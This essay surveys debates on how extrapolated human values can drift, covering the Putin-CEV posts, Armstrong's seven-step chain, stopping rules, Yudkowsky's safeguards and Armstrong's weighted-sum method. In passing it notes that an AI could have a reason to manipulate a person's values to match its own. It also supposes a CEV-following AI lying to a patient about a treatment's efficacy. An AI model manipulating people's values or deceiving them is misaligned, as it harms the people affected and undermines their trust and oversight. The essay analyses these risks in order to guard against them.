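In 2026 two LessWrong posts argued about what happens when the first self is not a well-meaning altruist. Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* imagines Putin with no need to hold on to power, able to learn any fact he wants and to make himself wiser. Habryka thinks that Putin would probably then want a world full of flourishing people. He argues that much of a dictator's cruelty comes from what it takes to stay in office, and that people reach such positions mainly through competence. He adds that Putin has friends and shares most humans' sense of beauty. A vengeful Putin might torture particular enemies forever, but Habryka thinks this would outweigh the good only if Putin created vast numbers of new victims.

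Habryka doesn't assume that all minds converge on moral truth, and he accepts that humans might diverge radically as they reflect. He compares the result with an empty universe, or with one shaped by the extrapolated values of some other mammal or a current language model. In the comments he put his confidence about Putin at over 90%. One commenter thought that many people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake, and expected a future in which Putin controlled a superhuman AI to be worse than extinction. The commenter also suggested that a religious zealot who lost his faith might still want hell to exist, because it had become his idea of justice.

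The reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, appeared on 6 May 2026 and begins with how the order of changes to a person can affect his final values. Suppose Hitler gains both perfect knowledge and the power to change his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he may discover that he blamed the Jews for things that had other causes, and drop his antisemitism. If the self-control comes first, he may realise that values can drift, worry about becoming more like the people he hates, and fix his Nazi ideals so that no later discovery can change them. Putting knowledge first seems better, but a biased man may misread what he learns, and correcting his bias would itself require changing his mind.

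The second Hitler does roughly what Armstrong wants to do. He foresees that his values might change into ones he now finds abhorrent, and he makes sure that his initial values win. Armstrong was speaking only about his own values, but a Nazi could make the same argument. Most readers would want Armstrong 1 to overrule Armstrong 7, but would want a wiser Hitler to overrule the actual one. In each case they seem to side with whichever self has values closer to their own, which gives no general reason to prefer first selves or last ones.

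Commenters on the reply disagreed about how much the order would matter. One gave the example of a man who dislikes beer. He could train himself to enjoy it and be glad that he had, or never try and never miss it, and both outcomes are stable. Another answered that such differences show only that a person has not finished thinking. Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports the same conclusion in whatever order it arrives, so the order would stop mattering for someone who reinterpreted old experiences in the light of new ones. That is a good answer for beliefs about facts, but it works for tastes only if they rest on such beliefs. This commenter thought they do, and gave the example of Hitler, whose enjoyment of feeling superior depended on a belief about his superiority that he could find to be false.

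Habryka treats reflection mainly as a way of removing false beliefs and the pressures of political life, and he expects the result to be recognisably human and mostly kind. The reply assumes that reflection tends to strengthen what a person is already like. On this account, good people want to stay good and may make themselves better, while people who don't care about others see no reason to start. Becoming more altruistic is then a reassuring sign, but Armstrong's chain also begins that way. The reply has a category for people who would destroy everything of value after gaining godlike powers, including those who bungle their self-modification, and Armstrong 7 would fit there.

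Neither post measures the effects of reflection. The reply gives a very rough guess that between 5 and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others for its own sake after reflection. One commenter put the share of people with more sadism than empathy at around 1%, rising to perhaps 10% among those who gain power. The same commenter looked at hereditary rulers who lived fairly free of pressure and judged that about half ruled well, while the others served the nobles around them. This is some evidence about people with power and security, but none of those rulers had unlimited knowledge or could rewrite their own motives. Habryka wondered whether a simple survey could show how many people would, on reflection, prefer to keep believing false things, but the respondents would not yet have done that reflection.

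## Rules and methods for limiting the drift

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong's post with an imagined scene in which he shows the seven steps to a young AI and tells it that CEV shouldn't work like this. The AI records the chain as a negative example, then asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state a general rule against it. In a continuation by the commenter cousin_it, the human admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI has no objection, but it first needs a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

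This is circular in the same way as defining wisdom, since a person has to choose his first improvement with the judgment he already has. cousin_it compared it to a problem Yudkowsky had studied in AI systems that build their own successors. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proofs therefore has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons the same way. The comparison is loose, since people don't approve changes to themselves by formal proof.

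Readers disagreed about which transition to forbid. Manfred chose the first, because someone who didn't know what he was doing would be unlikely to get the first few steps right. Manfred also thought the instruction "more altruism" was too vague to preserve anyone's values, and suggested asking for it through a specific mechanism that one understands well. leplen chose the step at which Armstrong 3 extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures, arguing that such equality is impossible. lukstafi, who accepted the story as far as Armstrong 6, chose the last step. But forbidding only that step would still leave a man who values everything, and would only stop him from acting on those values.

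Viliam_Bur suggested a general rule of never letting applause lights generalize automatically. An applause light is a word, such as "altruism", that people approve of before asking what it covers. The rule is good advice for a person, but it would not stop a chain whose steps were all described precisely.

### Stopping rules on the 15-point scale

Other commenters proposed procedures for deciding when to stop extrapolating. In the toy model, each version accepts a change of up to 15 points, and Armstrong 7 stands at 90. The model shows how far the process would go under each procedure.

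| Rule | Final position |
|---|---|
| Each version approves the next | 90 |
| Armstrong 1 approves every version himself | 15 |
| Armstrong 1 can veto the first change after seeing all that follows from it | 0 |
| The AI extrapolates two steps at most | 30 |
| The AI extrapolates three steps at most | 45 |
| Armstrong 1 hears the later versions argue their case | Depends on how far argument can move him |

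moridinamael thought that CEV already implied some kind of approval. Armstrong 2 would plead his case to Armstrong 1, and the process would continue only if Armstrong 1 accepted it. If each version judges only its own successor, this stops nothing, because no step is larger than the judge will tolerate. But moridinamael also wanted to keep Armstrong 1 throughout, as the only possible basis for coherence, and an Armstrong 1 who judged every version would stop at the second.

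nigerweiss suggested that the AI treat a change to someone's values like any other action and predict everything that would follow, including later changes. If the person as he is now disliked the result, the AI would not make the first change. Armstrong 1 would be glad to move to 15, but he loses that improvement too because it leads to 90. nigerweiss called this veto safe in some sense but not ideal. A deeply racist person would never accept a version of himself that had lost its racism through more information and less bias.

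As a compromise, nigerweiss proposed a cap of two or three steps, but Armstrong 1 would reject the result of two steps or of three. The cap's effect also depends on what counts as a step. If each change were half as large, two steps would cover only 15 points. nigerweiss would also allow the capped self to raise the limit later. Armstrong 3, at 30, could then permit two more steps, and Armstrong 5 another two, which would bring the process to 90. The cap therefore fails as a Schelling fence, which has to hold even when later selves want to move it.

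Carinthium proposed a limit based on persuasion instead of distance. The AI simulates an argument between the first and last selves, and if the first is convinced, the last self's values count as his extrapolated volition. If he isn't, the extrapolation goes only as far as the last version that can convince him. Viliam_Bur asked how the AI would tell conviction from hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation. People at the seventh stage might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate with lesser beings, because slower methods waste resources that could save lives.

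Carinthium then banned any method that the other party would see as unfair manipulation if he had all the facts. khafra replied that giving the first self all the facts would amount to showing him the whole argument, and that an AI able to select only the morally relevant facts would already have solved much of the original problem. khafra considered restricting the two selves to written if-then statements with probabilities attached, but wasn't sure even this would rule out brainwashing or convince many racists. Carinthium finally suggested letting each self have the facts he considers relevant, and accepted that a racist's extrapolated volition might remain racist.

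TsviBT wanted to look for coherence among the versions of a single person, keeping only what that person would want under nearly any reasonable extrapolation. TsviBT's example was an end to involuntary death. Armstrong 7 would veto even that if he counted as a reasonable extrapolation, so the rule needs some way to exclude him.

### The safeguards in the 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky had already tried to make an extrapolation less influential as it becomes less reliable. He considered muddle (self-contradiction), distance from the present self, and spread (unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow). As all three grow, the AI should quickly become less willing to act on a positive wish but keep heeding warnings for much longer.

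Yudkowsky considers a case in which our very distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Applied to rocks instead of cheesecake, this rule counts heavily against Armstrong 7's plan, which requires the AI to do something drastic because a distant self says so. But a prohibition needs less agreement than a plan, so the rule might still allow a ban on quarrying, and enough bans of that kind could make ordinary life very difficult.

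Before he finished the document, Yudkowsky moved the rules on coherence and influence out of the required starting procedure because he feared they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He left open whether he might restore some of them, so CEV doesn't clearly include this protection.

When spread and muddle become too great, the AI is supposed to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky wanted any failure of the extrapolation to be visible and safe. This helps if people's wishes are chaotic, but it may not help with Armstrong's chain, which could be entirely predictable.

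The clause that lets people's improved wishes replace the whole procedure also lets those wishes tell the system to shut down, which Yudkowsky calls an escape hatch. The AI also looks ahead for anything that would horrify people later and changes the rules in advance. This works when the later self regrets what happened, but Armstrong 7 regrets nothing, so the warning would have to come from an earlier version.

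Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person in the present who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was uneasy about this because he didn't know whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thought even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. He expected something about a good future to horrify people today, so a judge who rejected every shocking outcome would reject the good ones too.

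He therefore wanted the judge to be able to stop the process but not steer it. If the first outcome was unacceptable, the programmers might try another starting procedure, but he would allow them only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits and bring them closer to picking the future they liked. A Last Judge would very probably stop Armstrong 7, whose plan leaves nobody alive. The judge would have more trouble evaluating a drift that ended in a strange but comfortable future.

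### Armstrong's weighted sum

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong proposed a method for turning one person's inconsistent values into a single goal for an AI. He thought people had been trying to do this too elegantly. Hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, gives a complete answer but ignores much of what people value. Papers on the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, are thorough but cover a tiny part of morality.

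Armstrong wanted an answer that was complete and merely adequate. He considered an answer adequate if it doesn't lead to disaster according to the person's current values, and if any strong value or meta-preference strongly influences the result unless the person's other values point strongly the other way. The first condition alone rules out Armstrong 7's plan, since Armstrong 1 would consider it a disaster.

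A value in this method is any statement the person might agree with, and a reward is a score for how well things go in one respect. The AI estimates the weight of each value, from 0 to 100, and how far the value endorses each reward, from −1 to 1. It then adds everything up:

combined reward = Σ (weight of value × its endorsement of the reward × the reward)

Armstrong's example is a man who likes bacon and wants to keep slim. Always indulging gives a bacon reward of 1 and a slimness reward of 0, and never indulging gives the reverse. Armstrong doesn't set the weights, but suppose they are 40 for liking bacon and 60 for wanting to be slim, and that each value fully endorses its own reward. Suppose also that occasional indulgence gives a bacon reward of 0.6 and a slimness reward of 0.8. Armstrong adds the option of liposuction, which gives the man both rewards in full.

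| What the man does | Bacon reward | Slimness reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats bacon | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Never eats bacon | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Sometimes eats bacon | 0.6 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Always eats bacon and has liposuction | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Without liposuction, the best choice is a compromise that keeps both values. If the man also thinks "I'm not worried about my weight", that value endorses slimness at −1, so its weight is subtracted from the weight on slimness. If its weight is 50, slimness drops from 60 to 10, and always eating bacon becomes the best choice without liposuction. If its weight is 80, slimness drops to −20, and the AI would try to make him fat, which he never wanted. Armstrong prevents this by not letting such an objection push the total weight on slimness below zero.

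Values can endorse other values as well as rewards, so the method can include meta-preferences. To handle values that endorse one another in a circle, Armstrong arranges the values in an order, adjusts each one using only those before it, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose that caring about others has a weight of 30, and that wanting to be more altruistic has a weight of 40 and fully endorses it. The meta-preference comes first in half the orders and raises the weight of caring about others to 70. That weight stays at 30 in the rest, so the average is 50. The wish for more altruism has a limited effect, and the method never produces a more altruistic Armstrong 2 who would ask for another increase.

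Drift can still enter through the person's future opinions, which the AI has to consider because people haven't made up their minds about everything. The man has never thought about liposuction, so any objection he might form has no weight and the surgery looks like the best option. But he would turn against it if someone described it as something "lazy people can cheat by" doing, and favour it if the description began "efficient people can optimise by".

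Suppose his objection would have a weight of 60 after the first description and zero after the second. If the AI considers the two equally likely, it gives the objection an expected weight of 30. Surgery then scores 70 and loses to eating bacon sometimes, which scores 72. If the AI gives the second description a two-thirds chance, surgery scores 80 and wins.

Armstrong therefore counts only futures in which the person thinks about the question and develops his values "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. He calls the exact definition of these futures vitally important and admits that he hasn't established it. In the bacon example, whether the man has an operation depends on that definition.

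The first steps of CEV can enter the sum in the same way, through futures in which the person changes himself as he wishes. These steps affect the weights, as do his other values and his reactions to philosophical thought experiments. Armstrong expects that giving the steps more influence would make the result more coherent but increase the risk of losing important values.

He also discounts later opinions, at a suggested rate of a thousandth per day, so an opinion held a year from now counts about 69% as much as one held today. Suppose the weight a man puts on the good of rocks rises from 0 to 90 in six jumps of 15 and then stays there. The AI would give this value a weight of about 30 if the jumps came once a year, less than 1 if they came once a decade, and almost 90 if they came once a day. The discount protects well against slow drift but very little against fast drift, which matters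 if an AI can help people revise themselves quickly.

The person may also end up disagreeing with the AI. If he is equally likely to give a value a weight of 0 or 10 in the future, the AI uses the average, 5, which will not match his weight in either case. If he wants his values to match the AI's, the AI has a reason to manipulate him until they do.

### The 2019 agenda and concept extrapolation

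Armstrong expanded the method in his *Research Agenda v0.9*, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI would begin with partial preferences, the judgments people make within small mental models of a situation, such as wanting a certain friend to come to the cinema. It would put these on a common scale, weight them and combine them into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Armstrong wanted a utility function partly because it would stay fixed, while looser preferences could keep drifting in directions nobody controlled.

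He also suggested a way to keep a chain like the one in his story close to its starting point. A person would aim for what he, his idealized self and that self's idealized self would all consider good. In the toy model, the first three versions stand at 0, 15 and 30, and only 15 is within 15 points of all three, so Armstrong 1 can improve by one full step. If the fourth version, at 45, is added, no position is acceptable to everyone, so the rule works only if the person consults a few nearby selves or settles for a compromise.

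The interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that this was just a bias towards one's current self. Armstrong answered that one has to choose some set of preferences, and that, as in his torture example, enough pressure could give his future self any values. He was willing to average his present preferences with those of reasonable future selves, if someone could define "reasonable".

Perry also objected, based on Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that Armstrong's categories might fit human preferences badly. The essay argues that AI methods relying on massive computation have usually beaten methods that build in human knowledge by hand. Armstrong replied that the researchers Sutton describes could measure success, for example by whether a program won a game. Nobody has such a measure for human values, Armstrong said, so more data can't show how much to simplify them. That is a fair reply,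 but the lack of a measure would also make it hard to tell whether his own method had worked.

Armstrong gave the agenda a 10% chance of being possible in this form and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful elsewhere. He expected most people to reject any set of values simply because a computer had assigned it to them. He also had no definition that would distinguish continuing moral improvement from random drift.

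In the interview, Armstrong warned against moving too far into situations where people's moral categories break down. His later work on concept extrapolation deals with that problem more directly. It asks how an AI should extend a concept beyond the examples it learned from. In familiar cases of harm, something is usually damaged and someone usually suffers, but a broken rock is damaged without suffering. An AI that noticed this could consider both ways of extending "harm", and ask people which they meant or act cautiously, before it started protecting rocks. This would address how concepts widen in Armstrong's chain, though people whose values had already drifted might give the AI a bad answer.

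### Fixed constraints and plural goals

Some proposals avoid making an extrapolated endpoint the AI's target. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose that an AI pursue competence within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It can't break these constraints to get a better result, and it refuses if no acceptable action remains. For example, an AI following CEV could exaggerate how well a treatment works to encourage a patient to keep taking it, if it concluded that idealized humans would approve. Kazeev and Phan would forbid that lie whatever those humans wanted. They argue that almost any set of goals depends on accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, and that people can check an AI's performance on these today.

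These constraints would hinder Armstrong 7, since the AI could not deceive people about his plan or help him break the law. The constraints give less protection if the law changes too. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law mainly by how predictably and uniformly rules apply, and a rule condemning everyone equally could meet that standard. They keep separate safety limits on harmful but lawful requests, which would matter more here. They also want to publish the constraints in successive versions that anyone can challenge. This would help correct mistakes but also allow the constraints to change a little at a time.

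In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. They aim for a changing collection of goals that different people and communities choose for themselves, and don't assume that extrapolating flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. They also want many centres of oversight and the freedom to leave one arrangement for another. A person could ask an AI to help him put his long-term aims ahead of his impulses, but he would choose those aims himself.

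Under this arrangement, one person's bad drift need not determine everyone's future, and communities that haven't drifted can object. It does less for the person who drifts. Armstrong 1 could choose an AI that helps him become more altruistic, and Armstrong 2 could do the same. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to keep adapting as people's values change, so each new version of Armstrong would get help pursuing his own idea of improvement. The safety requirement might stop Armstrong 7 from harming others, but it would not prevent the changes in his values that made him want to.
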